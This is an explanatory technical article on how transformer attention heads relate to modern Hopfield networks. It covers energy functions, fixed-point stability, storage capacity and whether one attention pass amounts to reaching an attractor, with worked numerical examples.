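# Attractor dynamics of transformer attention heads and how many stored patterns they use

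## What are attention heads, stored patterns and attractors?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. For each token of a text (a word or a piece of one), the head assigns a weight to every token visible from that position and returns a weighted average of vectors that represent those tokens. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) showed that the attention formula matches the update rule of a modern Hopfield network, a mathematical model of memory whose state moves towards stored patterns. The states where such a system settles are called attractors. If this description fits the heads of a trained model, one can count how many stored patterns each head's average draws on, as researchers have begun to do.

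### A transformer layer and the residual stream

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, with 512 numbers per token and two stacks of six layers, one for the source sentence and one for the translation. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. In language models like GPT-3, each layer uses attention to move information from one token's vector to another's. A feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately, with the same weights at every position.

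Each part adds its result to the vector it receives instead of overwriting it, so at any depth the vector is the token's initial embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. Layers affect one another only through the stream, which does no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

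An attention layer contains several heads. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues had eight, each working in 64 dimensions. They described the layer as joining the eight outputs end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to giving each head its own smaller matrix and adding the eight results into the residual stream. The heads therefore work independently, which is why researchers can study a single head on its own.

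### Queries, keys and values

A head has three learned matrices. Multiplying a token's residual stream vector by each of them produces three shorter vectors, the token's query, key and value. To update one token, the head takes that token's query and computes its inner product with the key of every visible token (it multiplies the entries pairwise and adds them up). This gives one score per token. The head divides the scores by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key, and applies the softmax function: it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The outcome is a set of positive softmax weights that sum to 1. With these weights the head averages the value vectors. For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the calculation is

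Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k) V.

Another learned matrix maps the average back to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the stream. Models that generate text also apply a mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity so that its weight is zero. The third token, for example, attends only to itself and the two tokens before it.

In this example, a head is updating "slept" in the text "the cat slept". Its keys have four entries, so √d_k = 2, and the query of "slept" is (1, 1, 1, 1). The other numbers are invented.

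| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Softmax weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |
| cat | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| slept | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |

The three exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives the weights 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245. The output is 0.090 × (1, 1) + 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1), or (0.755, 0.335). It is closest to the value of "cat", but the other two tokens get about a third of the weight.

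The weights depend only on queries and keys, so changing the value vector for "cat" would leave its weight at 0.665. Elhage and colleagues treat this as the main fact about heads: which tokens a head takes information from is separate from what information it takes.

Dividing the scores by √d_k spreads the attention weight more evenly across the tokens. Without the division, the weight on "cat" would rise to 0.867. If the head doubled the scores instead of halving them, the weight would be 0.982, and if it multiplied them by a number close to zero, each token would get about a third. The multiplier is called the inverse temperature, β, a name from statistical physics, and standard attention sets it to 1/√d_k. Vaswani and colleagues chose that value because they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny, which slows learning. If the entries of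 queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their inner product has variance d_k, so with 64 entries a typical unscaled score is about 8 in size.

### Fixed points, attractors and basins

A dynamical system is a state together with a rule that turns each state into the next. For example, the state can be a number and the rule can be to square it. Starting from 0.9, the rule produces 0.81, 0.66, 0.43 and so on, approaching 0. Starting from 1.1, it produces 1.21, 1.46, 2.14 and grows without end. The states 0 and 1 are called fixed points because the rule leaves them unchanged. Only 0 is an attractor, because nearby states converge to it, while states near 1 move away from 1. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting states that converge to it, which for 0 is every number between −1 and 1.

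Systems with many variables can also cycle through the same states forever or wander chaotically. Memory models of the Hopfield family are built to prevent this. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) describes how they do so with an energy function, which assigns each state a number that has a lower limit and that no step of the rule can raise. It compares the state to a ball rolling downhill, which must eventually stop in a hollow or reach level ground. A memory is then a hollow, and recall is the ball's roll towards it from wherever a question or cue has placed the ball.

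### The Hopfield network of 1982

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, wanted a physical system that could recover a whole item from part of it. For example, the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should be enough to retrieve a full journal reference stored in memory. Associative memories and recurrent networks already existed, but Hopfield contributed the idea of recall as a process that descends in energy.

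The network has d units, each with two possible states. Hopfield used 0 and 1, but −1 and +1 make the algebra shorter. Every pair of units i and j has a connection of strength J_ij, the same in both directions, and no unit connects to itself. To store a set of patterns, one sets J_ij to the sum, over the patterns, of the product of entries i and j. Units that agree in most patterns thus get a positive connection, and units that mostly disagree get a negative one. The energy of a state s is

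E = −½ Σ J_ij s_i s_j, summed over all i ≠ j.

Units update asynchronously, one at a time. The chosen unit i adds up the states of the others, each multiplied by its connection strength, and takes the sign of this total, h_i, as its new state. If the unit flips, the energy changes by exactly 2 s_i h_i, where s_i is the old state, because the connections are symmetric. A unit flips only if s_i and h_i have opposite signs, so the change is negative. Since there are finitely many states, the energy cannot fall forever, and the network eventually stops changing.

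For example, a network of four units that stores the single pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1) can correct a damaged copy whose first entry is wrong, (−1, −1, +1, −1). The damaged state has energy 0. The other three units all push the first one towards +1, with a total input of 3, so it flips when it is updated. The energy drops to −6, and no further update changes the state. If another unit had been updated first, it would have kept its value, since two of its three neighbours support it.

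*Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) explains when the energy argument can fail. If the connections between two units differ by direction, the energy does not generally exist, and if all units update simultaneously, the network can flip back and forth between two states. Settling into a stable state also does not guarantee that the network has recalled the right memory. In Hopfield's simulations of a 30-unit network storing five random patterns, about 85% of random starting states ended in an assigned memory, 10% in stable states with no obvious meaning, and the rest very close to a memory. The network reached the nearest stored pattern more than 90% of the time when it started at most five units away from it, and about 20% of the time when it started twelve units away.

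Even in the classical network, some unintended attractors are blends of several stored patterns. One such blend sets each unit to the majority value among three unrelated random patterns. Dehghani notes that in a large network this mixture can be stable, even though its energy is higher than that of a single stored pattern, and that it matches each of the three patterns equally well.

### Dense associative memory

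Hopfield found that recall in his 1982 network of d units broke down beyond about 0.15d stored patterns. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky later put the limit at about 0.138d, usually rounded to 0.14d, for a very large network storing independent random patterns. At that limit, a network of 100 units holds about 14 patterns.

The form of the energy function explains the low storage limit. Each pattern contributes the square of its overlap (inner product) with the current state. If the state of a 100-unit network exactly matches one pattern, that pattern has an overlap of 100 and contributes 10,000. An unrelated pattern typically has an overlap of about 10 in size and contributes about 100. A hundred unrelated patterns therefore together contribute about as much as the correct one, and their combined effect spoils recall long before there are a hundred of them.

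Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, replaced the square with a steeper function, such as a higher power n. With n = 3, the right pattern contributes about a thousand times as much as a typical unrelated one, compared with a hundred times for the square. If a small share of units may be wrong, capacity grows as d to the power n − 1. Their formula for error-free recall gives about 11 patterns in a 100-unit network when n = 2 and about 360 when n = 3. At low n, many patterns contribute about equally to the result, but as n grows without limit, the pattern with the largest overlap alone determines it.

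The next year Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, extended this approach to the exponential function. They proved that a large network of this kind with d units can hold e^(αd) random patterns for any α below (ln 2)/2. The limit is just short of 2^(d/2) patterns, or about 10^15 for 100 units. The theorem also shows that the basins don't shrink to nothing despite this crowding, so the network can still repair damaged patterns. If a tenth of the units in the cue are wrong, a single update of each unit restores the pattern as long as α stays below about 0.184, which for 100 units means roughly 100 million patterns.

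All of these figures are for random patterns. The words of a text are not random, and Dehghani warns that correlated or poorly separated patterns can merge. The link to attention came three years later, when *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* moved from binary to continuous states and used an energy whose update rule is a softmax-weighted average.

### What a head stores

A classical Hopfield network stores its patterns in its connections, so they stay the same from one cue to the next. In an attention head, the stored patterns are the keys of the tokens in the current context. The text "the cat slept" supplies three patterns, a fourth word adds another, and a new text replaces them all. The query serves as the damaged cue and is called the state pattern.

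An attention head retains only the matrices that produce queries, keys and values after training. Its stored patterns are not individual training examples, although Krotov and colleagues explain that the memories in some other associative memories are. Saying that a head retrieves a stored pattern therefore does not mean that the model recites something from its training data. Capacity results also have an unusual meaning here, because the number of patterns a head must distinguish is the number of tokens it can attend to.

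*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* identifies three kinds of fixed point for the attention update: an average over all stored patterns, averages over a subset of them, and points that hold a single pattern. It can be hard to say which kind describes a given head. In the small example, "cat" has 0.665 of the weight, so one could say that the head selects that token and lets in some noise. But the most common count is the smallest number of weights that together reach 0.90, and by that count the head uses two of the three tokens.

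The word "attractor" is difficult to apply to attention heads because it describes what happens when a rule acts repeatedly on its own output. An associative memory runs until its state stops changing, but each head applies the formula only once, and the next layer has different matrices. Krotov and colleagues observe that a transformer with ten layers must give an answer after exactly ten steps, however hard the question is. Does a head select one token, average a group of tokens or average all of them, and is "attractor" the right word for what it does?

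## What fixed points does the attention update have?

Suppose a head's keys stay fixed and the weighted average of the keys repeatedly becomes the next query. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* proved that an energy falls along the resulting sequence of queries and that the steps shrink to zero. The query can end up near the average of all the keys, near the average of a group of similar keys, or near a single key. The outcome depends on how far apart the keys are, the inverse temperature β, and sometimes the starting query.

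### The energy function

The network stores N patterns x_1, …, x_N, each a vector of d numbers, which form the columns of a matrix X. The state ξ is also a vector of d numbers, and M is the length of the longest pattern. Demircigil and colleagues had used an energy equal to minus the sum of the exponentials of the overlaps, for states made of −1s and +1s. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* takes the logarithm of that sum and adds a term for the length of the state:

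E(ξ) = −(1/β) ln Σ exp(β x_iᵀξ) + ½ ξᵀξ + (1/β) ln N + ½ M².

The inner product x_iᵀξ measures the overlap of pattern i with the state, and the sum runs over all patterns. The log-sum-exp expression (1/β) ln Σ exp(β x_iᵀξ) smoothly approximates the largest overlap, and the two are almost equal when one overlap is well above the others. States that match a pattern therefore have low energy. With this term alone, the energy could decrease without limit as the state grew longer. Binary states all have the same length, so the older models did not have this problem. The term ½ ξᵀξ solves it for continuous states, and the two constants keep the energy from going below zero.

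When all patterns have the same length, the energy can be rewritten as

E(ξ) = −(1/β) ln [ (1/N) Σ exp(−½ β ‖x_i − ξ‖²) ],

where ‖x_i − ξ‖ is the distance from the state to pattern i. Each term in the sum is a bell-shaped bump centred on one pattern, with a width of 1/√β. The energy is low where the bumps are high. Wide bumps run together into one, while narrow bumps stay apart, so raising β can split one hollow in the energy into several.

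### Why an update cannot raise the energy

The derivation uses the concave-convex procedure, a method for minimising a function that is the sum of a convex part (curved like a bowl) and a concave part (curved like a dome). Here the convex part is ½ ξᵀξ and the concave part is minus the log-sum-exp.

A plane that touches a dome at one point lies on or above it everywhere else. One can therefore replace the dome with the plane that touches it at the current state, ξ_old. Adding the bowl gives a simpler function,

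B(ξ) = ½ ξᵀξ − ξᵀ X softmax(βXᵀξ_old) + constant,

which equals the energy at ξ_old and is at least as large everywhere else. The softmax appears because it is what one gets by differentiating a log-sum-exp. B is a plain bowl with a single lowest point, where its gradient ξ − X softmax(βXᵀξ_old) is zero. Moving there is the update:

ξ_new = X softmax(βXᵀξ_old).

The energy cannot rise, because

E(ξ_new) ≤ B(ξ_new) ≤ B(ξ_old) = E(ξ_old).

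The first step holds because B is never below E, the second because ξ_new minimizes B, and the last because B and E are equal at ξ_old. B exceeds its minimum by half the squared distance from ξ_new, so each update lowers the energy by at least half the squared length of the step. The energy therefore stays the same only if the state does not move.

Dehghani writes the gradient of the energy as ξ − X softmax(βXᵀξ). Subtracting this gradient from ξ gives the attention update, so the update is also gradient descent with a step size of 1. All entries of the state change at once, but the energy argument rules out the endless flipping that simultaneous updates could cause in the 1982 Hopfield network.

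### The same step in an attention head

Each part of the update has a counterpart in the attention formula:

| Hopfield network | Attention head |
|---|---|
| State pattern ξ | Query of the token being updated |
| Stored pattern x_i | Key of visible token i |
| β | 1/√d_k |
| β x_iᵀξ | Scaled score of token i |
| softmax(βXᵀξ) | Softmax weights |
| New state, X softmax(βXᵀξ) | Weighted average of the keys |
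| New state multiplied by a matrix W_V | Weighted average of the values |

The last row holds because multiplying an average of keys by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each key and then averaging. If the values are the keys times W_V, the two formulas are identical. In a standard transformer, the values come directly from the token vectors instead, and a head makes only one update.

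The attention weights depend on the length of the patterns as well as on β. Doubling the length of every pattern and of the state multiplies all overlaps by four, which has the same effect on the weights as quadrupling β. For a head with 64-entry keys, β = 1/√d_k is only 0.125. But if the entries of a key have variance 1, the key is about 8 units long, and β times its squared length is 8. The head then behaves like a network with patterns of length 1 and β = 8.

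### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The first theorem in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* states that from any starting state, the energy converges to the energy of some fixed point. This alone does not mean that the state converges, since it could in principle drift along a region of constant energy. The second theorem states that the steps shrink to zero and that the state either converges to one fixed point or keeps approaching a connected set of fixed points with the same energy. If only finitely many fixed points have that energy, the state converges to one of them. Neither theorem assumes anything about how the patterns are arranged.

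Hess and Morris (2025) explain in *Associative Memory and Generative Diffusion in the Zero-noise Limit* why the flat valley is an exception. Almost all smooth energy landscapes, in a precise mathematical sense, have finitely many, isolated fixed points.

A fixed point can be a saddle instead of an attractor. A saddle is a low point in some directions and a high point in others, like a mountain pass. A state that starts exactly on a saddle stays there, but most nearby states move away, so Hess and Morris count only attractors as memories.

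### How to tell whether a fixed point is stable

The test uses the Jacobian, a matrix J that describes how a small change in the state alters the result of the update. For the attention update it has a simple form:

J = β Var_p[x].

Var_p[x] is the covariance matrix of the patterns, with each pattern i weighted by its softmax weight p_i. It measures how widely the patterns that receive weight are spread in each direction. Near a fixed point, one update multiplies a small displacement by J. If the largest eigenvalue of J is below 1, displacements shrink and the fixed point is stable. If it is above 1, some displacements grow. The eigenvalues are never negative, so a state close to a fixed point approaches or leaves it without oscillating.

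A fixed point is thus stable if the patterns that share the weight are close together compared with 1/√β. The three kinds of fixed point meet this condition in different ways: all the patterns are close together, the weight falls on a group of similar patterns, or one pattern has nearly all the weight.

### An average over all patterns

Let m_max be the largest distance from any pattern to the mean of all patterns. If β m_max² is less than 1, every update brings any two states closer together. The update then has only one fixed point, and all starting states converge to it.

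*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* describes this state as close to the arithmetic mean of the patterns, with weights close to 1/N. If the patterns are centred, meaning that their mean is the zero vector, the mean is an exact fixed point at every β, because every pattern has zero overlap with it and so gets the same weight. This fixed point is stable if β times the largest variance of the patterns in any direction is below 1. For a head with 64-entry keys, that variance would have to exceed 8 to make the mean unstable. If the patterns are not centred, the single fixed point can be some way from the mean.

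### A point near one pattern

The separation of pattern i, written Δ_i, is its inner product with itself minus its largest inner product with any other pattern. For patterns of equal length, this is half the squared distance to the nearest neighbour. When lengths differ, the separation can be negative. For example, the pattern (1, 0) has an inner product of 1 with itself and 2 with the pattern (2, 0), so its separation from that pattern is −1. A state that starts at the shorter pattern therefore gives more weight to the longer one.

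If the separation is large enough, there is a stable fixed point close to the pattern. The proof requires

Δ_i ≥ 2/(βN) + (1/β) ln(2(N − 1)NβM²).

The required separation grows only logarithmically with the number of patterns and falls roughly in proportion to 1/β. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a fixed point near the pattern often exists when the separation is well below the required value.

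*Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) distinguishes retrieval, where the energy has a local minimum near the pattern, from exact retrieval, where the minimum is at the pattern. The attention update never exactly retrieves distinct patterns of equal length, because every softmax weight is positive and so the other patterns shift the average slightly away from the retrieved one.

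### An average over a group

If a few patterns are similar and far from the rest, there is a fixed point near their average, which *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* calls a metastable state. The proof combines the two previous conditions: the group must be compact, meaning that β times the squared distance from its centre to its farthest member is less than 1, and its centre must be well separated from all patterns outside the group. States that start near the average converge to this fixed point, including those that start at one of the group's patterns.

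### An example with three patterns

Take the patterns x_1 = (1, 0), x_2 = (0.96, 0.28) and x_3 = (−1, 0), all of length 1. The first two point in similar directions, with an inner product of 0.96, so each has a separation of only 0.04. The third points the other way and has a separation of 1.96. The state starts at x_1.

At β = 5, the overlaps 1, 0.96 and −1 become scores of 5, 4.8 and −5. Their exponentials are 148.4, 121.5 and 0.007, which give weights of 0.550, 0.450 and 0.00002. The new state is (0.982, 0.126), and the next two updates give (0.980, 0.139) and (0.980, 0.140). The state started exactly at a stored pattern but moved to the midpoint of x_1 and x_2. Over the first two updates, the energy falls from 0.1001 to 0.0912 and then to 0.0911.

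The same calculation at other values of β gives these results:

| β | Start | Final state | Weights on x_1, x_2, x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any | (0.531, 0.108) | 0.386, 0.387, 0.227 |
| 5 | x_1 or x_2 | (0.980, 0.140) | 0.500, 0.500, 0.00003 |
| 5 | x_3 | (−1.000, 0.000) | 0.00005, 0.00006, 0.9999 |
| 100 | x_1 | (0.999, 0.006) | 0.979, 0.021, about 0 |
| 100 | x_2 | (0.961, 0.274) | 0.021, 0.979, about 0 |

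At β = 0.5, even a state that starts at x_3 moves to the side of the other two patterns. Its first two updates take it to (−0.156, 0.060) and (0.252, 0.089). The condition for a single fixed point holds, since m_max² is 1.75 and β m_max² is 0.88. The patterns are not centred, and the fixed point is well away from their mean of (0.32, 0.093). It is a weighted average of all three patterns, with less weight on x_3 than on either of the others.

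As β rises, this fixed point moves towards the midpoint of x_1 and x_2. At a β of about 1.7, a second stable fixed point appears on the side of x_3. By β = 100, x_1 and x_2 each have their own stable fixed point.

### Where the midpoint loses stability

At the midpoint, x_1 and x_2 each have half the weight. By β = 50 the share of x_3 is below 10^−42, so it can be ignored. The covariance of two equally likely points is greatest along the line that joins them, where it equals a quarter of their squared distance. The difference between x_1 and x_2 is (0.04, −0.28), with a squared length of 0.0016 + 0.0784 = 0.08. The largest eigenvalue of J is therefore

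β × 0.08/4 = 0.02β,

which reaches 1 at β = 50. At β = 5 the eigenvalue is 0.1, and each update in the example did indeed remove about nine-tenths of the remaining distance. At β = 100 it is 2. The midpoint is still a fixed point, but now it is a saddle, and a small displacement towards x_1 or x_2 doubles with each update.

The picture of bumps gives the same threshold. Two equal bell-shaped bumps merge into a single peak if their centres are no more than two widths apart. At β = 50 the width is 1/√50 = 0.141, so the distance between x_1 and x_2, which is 0.283, equals two widths.

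The general conditions are less sharp. The condition for a group of patterns guarantees a fixed point near the midpoint for β from about 9 to just under 50. The upper end is right, but the range doesn't include the state at β = 5. The condition for a single pattern doesn't apply to x_1 until β reaches about 213.

The number of weights needed to reach 0.90 also does not change at β = 50, where the fixed point changes. Just above 50, x_1 and x_2 have separate fixed points, but at each one the other pattern still holds a large share of the weight. The nearest pattern holds 0.90 of the weight by itself only when β is above about 69.

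### Separation and β act together

For two patterns of equal length, a quarter of their squared distance is Δ/2. The midpoint therefore loses stability when βΔ = 2, and in the example 50 × 0.04 is indeed 2. Koulischer, Goemaere and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Temperature-Dependent Phase Transition in Modern Hopfield Networks*, studied the more general case of N patterns that all have the same length and the same angle θ between them. The update of the softmax weights p then simplifies to

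p_new = softmax(β_eff p), with β_eff = β‖x‖²(1 − cos θ).

This effective inverse temperature is βΔ, so β and the separation Δ matter only through their product. Very similar patterns and shorter patterns need a much higher β to have separate fixed points. Two keys of length 8 in a head with 64-entry keys have βΔ = 8(1 − cos θ), which exceeds 2 only if the cosine of the angle θ between them is below 0.75.

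Koulischer and colleagues describe a phase transition at a critical β_eff, where the average over all patterns loses stability and N fixed points near single patterns appear. Both happen at once with two patterns, but with three or more, the single-pattern fixed points appear while the average is still stable, at the critical value given by their equations. The Jacobian's largest eigenvalue at the uniform average is βΔ/N, so the average stays stable until βΔ = N. With three patterns, the single-pattern fixed points appear at a βΔ of about 2.75, and the average loses stability at 3. With 64 patterns, the two values are about 6.9 and 64.

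Between the two values, the fixed point that the update reaches depends on the starting state. For example, 64 mutually perpendicular keys of length 8 have βΔ = 8, which is in this range. A query equal to one of the keys leads to a fixed point with about 0.97 of the weight on that key. A query at the average of all the keys stays there, and queries close enough to the average converge to it. The keys and β alone are therefore not always enough to classify a head's fixed point.

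Patterns with equal angles between them are a special case, and a space of d dimensions can hold at most d + 1 of them. To test less regular patterns, Koulischer and colleagues stored 25, 50 or 100 randomly chosen images of handwritten digits, started the network from noisy copies and counted how many different minima it reached. They found the same kind of transition as β increased, but did not work out an effective inverse temperature for these patterns.

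### "Metastable" states are real fixed points

The metastable states in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* are fixed points to which iterations converge. Once the state reaches one, it never leaves, because the update has no random noise that could move it away. This differs from the usage in physics, where a metastable state lasts for a long time but is not the most stable state available, such as water that remains liquid below its freezing point.

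They also need not have higher energy than a single-pattern state. In the example at β = 5, the energy is 0.091 at the midpoint of x_1 and x_2 and 0.220 at the fixed point near x_3. Unlike the three-pattern blends of the classical network, this average of two patterns is the global energy minimum, because both patterns contribute to the log-sum-exp there. The theory of token clustering across layers uses "metastable" in the more usual sense, for clusters that last a long time and then merge.

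### How many patterns can have their own fixed point?

The capacity theorem in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* concerns only the third kind of fixed point. A pattern counts as stored if there is a ball around it in which every state converges to a single fixed point, and if the balls of different patterns do not overlap. The patterns must be random points on a sphere of radius K√(d − 1), where K is a constant. With probability at least 1 − q, the network can then store at least

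N = √q · c^((d−1)/4)

patterns. The base c is the solution of c(a + ln c) = b, where b = 2K²β/5 and a = (2/(d − 1))(1 + ln(2βK²q(d − 1))). The theorem also requires c to be at least (2/√q)^(4/(d−1)), which ensures that the formula gives at least two patterns.

The proof derives the likely distance between the closest two of N random points, then shows that even that pair meets the separation condition for a single-pattern fixed point. The required separation grows with ln N, while the number of points that fit on the sphere at a given separation grows exponentially with d, so N can also grow exponentially with d.

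The guaranteed capacity grows rapidly with dimension. One of the paper's examples has β = 1, K = 3, d = 20 and a failure probability of 0.001. The base is then 3.15, and the guaranteed capacity is about seven patterns. With d = 100 and the other values unchanged, it is about 45 billion. The proof uses balls of radius 1/(βNM), which shrink as the number of patterns grows. For 45 billion patterns, each about 30 units long, the radius is less than 10^−12. The real basins may be larger, but the theorem does not show that the network could correct any noticeable error with that many patterns stored.

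The theorem does not apply to a typical head with 64-entry keys, β = 1/8 and K = 1 (about right for entries with variance 1). With the same failure probability, c is about 1.15, below the required 1.30. If the keys had three times the norm, the theorem would guarantee about seven patterns. These are lower bounds, and the example of 64 perpendicular keys shows that a head of this size can have many more single-pattern fixed points if its keys are well spaced.

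An appendix to the paper gives higher capacities for patterns that can be placed freely on the sphere, but the proof of the first result has an error. It assumes that 4^(d−1) patterns can all be at least 90 degrees apart, when at most 2d patterns can be in d dimensions.

In *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, Lucibello and Mézard (2023) later distinguished two meanings of capacity for networks that store e^(αd) random patterns. One is the largest α at which the network almost certainly retrieves a randomly chosen pattern, and the other is the largest α at which it retrieves every pattern. For very large d, they found an exact formula for the first and bounds on the second.

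## Does one pass through a head count as reaching an attractor?

A transformer applies each head once, but an attractor is defined by what happens under repeated updates. If a head's keys are far enough apart, one update can land so close to a fixed point that more updates would change almost nothing. But a standard head does not feed its output back to the same keys as a new query, and in several experiments repeating the update made the result worse. One pass is therefore enough to call a head a retrieval step, but not an attractor network.

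### How close one update gets

*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* gives two bounds for a single update. Let f(ξ) be the state after the update and x_i* the fixed point near pattern x_i. Let r be the distance from the pattern to the query or to the fixed point, whichever is larger. The remaining distance to the fixed point satisfies

‖f(ξ) − x_i*‖ ≤ 2βN(N − 1)M² exp(−β(Δ_i − 2rM)) · ‖ξ − x_i*‖,

and the distance to the pattern itself satisfies

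‖f(ξ) − x_i‖ ≤ 2(N − 1)M exp(−β(Δ_i − 2rM)).

Both bounds shrink exponentially as the separation Δ_i grows. This is the main argument for using attractor language to describe a network that runs each layer only once.

The second bound follows easily when the query equals pattern i. Every other pattern then has a scaled score at least βΔ_i lower, so its weight is at most exp(−βΔ_i). The N − 1 other patterns are each at most 2M away from pattern i, so together they can move the average away from it by at most 2(N − 1)M exp(−βΔ_i).

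For a head with 64-entry keys and 512 visible tokens, β is 1/8 and the error bound is 1,022 × exp(−Δ/8) × M, where Δ is the separation and M is the largest pattern norm. To bring the bound down to 1% of M, Δ must be at least 8 ln(102,200), or about 92. Keys whose entries have variance 1 have a length of about 8. If all other keys are perpendicular to the one in the query, Δ is about 64 and the bound is 34% of M. The keys would need a length of about 9.6 to reach a separation of 92.

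The bound is sufficient but not necessary. It assumes that all 511 other keys score as high as the closest competitor and lie as far from the pattern as possible. If all keys have length 8, and only one competes with the pattern while the other 510 point the opposite way from it, a separation of about 38 keeps the error below 1%.

The bound also weakens quickly as the query moves away from the pattern. With keys of length 8, each unit of distance subtracts 16 from the separation. A query of length 8 at an angle of 60 degrees to its key is 8 units away, which subtracts 128, the largest separation that two keys of this length can have. The bound then guarantees nothing, although the head may still select that key, because the key's weight depends only on the scores. With 512 tokens, a key gets at least 0.90 of the weight if its scaled score exceeds every other by 8.4, even if the query is far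 from the key.

Neither bound covers averages over a group, because similar patterns have a small separation. In the earlier example with three patterns and β = 5, the separation of x_1 is 0.04 and the error bound is 3.3, which is larger than the distance between any two patterns. Yet each update in that example removes about nine-tenths of the remaining distance to the group average. Convergence slows as β approaches 50, where the midpoint of x_1 and x_2 becomes unstable. At β = 45, an update removes only a tenth of a small displacement from the midpoint, so one pass can stop far short of the group average.

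### Where a standard head departs from the Hopfield update

Dehghani notes that a standard transformer computes its values separately from its keys, so a head's output is still a memory lookup with softmax weights, but it is not generally the next state in the energy descent.

A head can retrieve one item accurately on each pass and still never settle when its outputs are fed back as queries. Suppose a head has three perpendicular keys and a high β, and the value of each key is the next key, with the third leading back to the first. A query at key 1 returns almost exactly key 2. If that output becomes the next query, the head returns key 3, then key 1, and the cycle repeats. The values here are a linear function of the keys, so one attention pass equals a Hopfield update followed by multiplication by a matrix, but that linear relationship doesn't guarantee that repeated passes converge.

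Separate query and key matrices cause no problem in a single pass, since the query can be any starting state, but they matter when the output has to become a new query. That output passes through the head's output matrix into the residual stream and then through the query matrix, and these steps don't necessarily return a key's content to that key's position.

Poc-López and Aguilera (2024), in *Dynamical Mean-Field Theory of Self-Attention Neural Networks*, studied such a loop. Separate query and key weights make the interactions in their model asymmetric, so it has no energy function that must decrease. The model has binary tokens and weights, uses a context of four tokens, and feeds each output back as the next token. When they varied the output temperature of one network, it moved between periodic, quasi-periodic and chaotic behaviour. They chose the network and its settings by hand to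 show a variety of dynamics, and they left out residual connections, normalisation and feed-forward layers. Their loop is also a form of text generation, so the stored keys change at every step. The result shows that attention with feedback need not settle, but it doesn't show that heads inside a language model behave chaotically.

Asymmetry also matters if all tokens update at once, because a joint energy of the usual kind requires token A to affect token B as B affects A. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) measured the symmetry of the matrix that combines the query and key weights. Models that read text in both directions, such as BERT, had more symmetric matrices than models that generate text from left to right. The causal mask makes left-to-right models even more one-sided, because later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. For a single token, however, the mask only removes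 some stored patterns, and the energy argument works if the remaining keys stay fixed.

A Hopfield network replaces the old state with a weighted average of the stored patterns, while a transformer's residual connection adds the head's output to the old state. If the only stored pattern is k and the head outputs k unchanged, the state goes from ξ to ξ + k, then ξ + 2k and so on, without reaching a fixed point. Normalisation, which rescales each vector before or after a layer, can stop this growth, and the state's direction then turns towards k. But the state is now restricted to vectors of fixed length, and the convergence theorems for the Hopfield update do not cover these dynamics.

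The addition also preserves information that a pure Hopfield update loses. In *Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer*, Sargolzaei (2026) points out that the update depends on the query only through its inner products with the patterns, so one step erases any part of the query perpendicular to all of them. The residual stream keeps that part for later layers.

Each head in a layer has its own keys, and all the heads add their outputs to the same residual stream. Even if each head had an energy function, their combined output would update the state, and a state that this combined update leaves unchanged need not be a fixed point of any single head. The next layer has different weight matrices and receives token vectors that the feed-forward network has changed. Its heads compute new keys, so it does not continue the descent that the first layer began.

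### A layer as one step of energy descent

Some of these differences disappear if one changes the energy and ties certain weights together. Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, assign each token position the energy

E(x) = −(1/β) Σ_k ln Σ_j exp(β a_kjᵀx), with a_kj = W_Q,kᵀ W_K,k h_j.

The first sum runs over the heads k and the second over the visible tokens j, while h_j is the vector of token j and W_Q,k and W_K,k are the query and key matrices of head k. The state x starts as the token's own vector. One gradient step of size 1 gives

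x_new = x + Σ_k Σ_j p_kj a_kj,

where p_kj is the softmax weight that head k gives to token j. This already contains the residual addition, the sum over heads and the causal mask. A standard layer has the same form, but the vector it adds for token j is the product of head k's output and value matrices applied to h_j. The two agree if that product equals W_Q,kᵀ W_K,k. Xu and colleagues enforce this by using the key matrix also for the values and the query matrix also for the output. The condition makes a layer a descent step, but standard training does not impose it.

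A step can also lower an energy without approaching an attractor. This energy lacks the term ½ξᵀξ that bounds the Hopfield energy from below. It is a sum of concave functions, so every point where its gradient vanishes is a maximum. Repeated steps lower the energy but have no minimum to converge to unless something limits the length of the state. Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as Intrinsic Optimizer*, derive the same kind of descent step under the same condition on the matrices, up to a scale factor. They prove that when the vectors have a maximum length, the minima of this form of the energy can lie only at the boundary of the allowed region.

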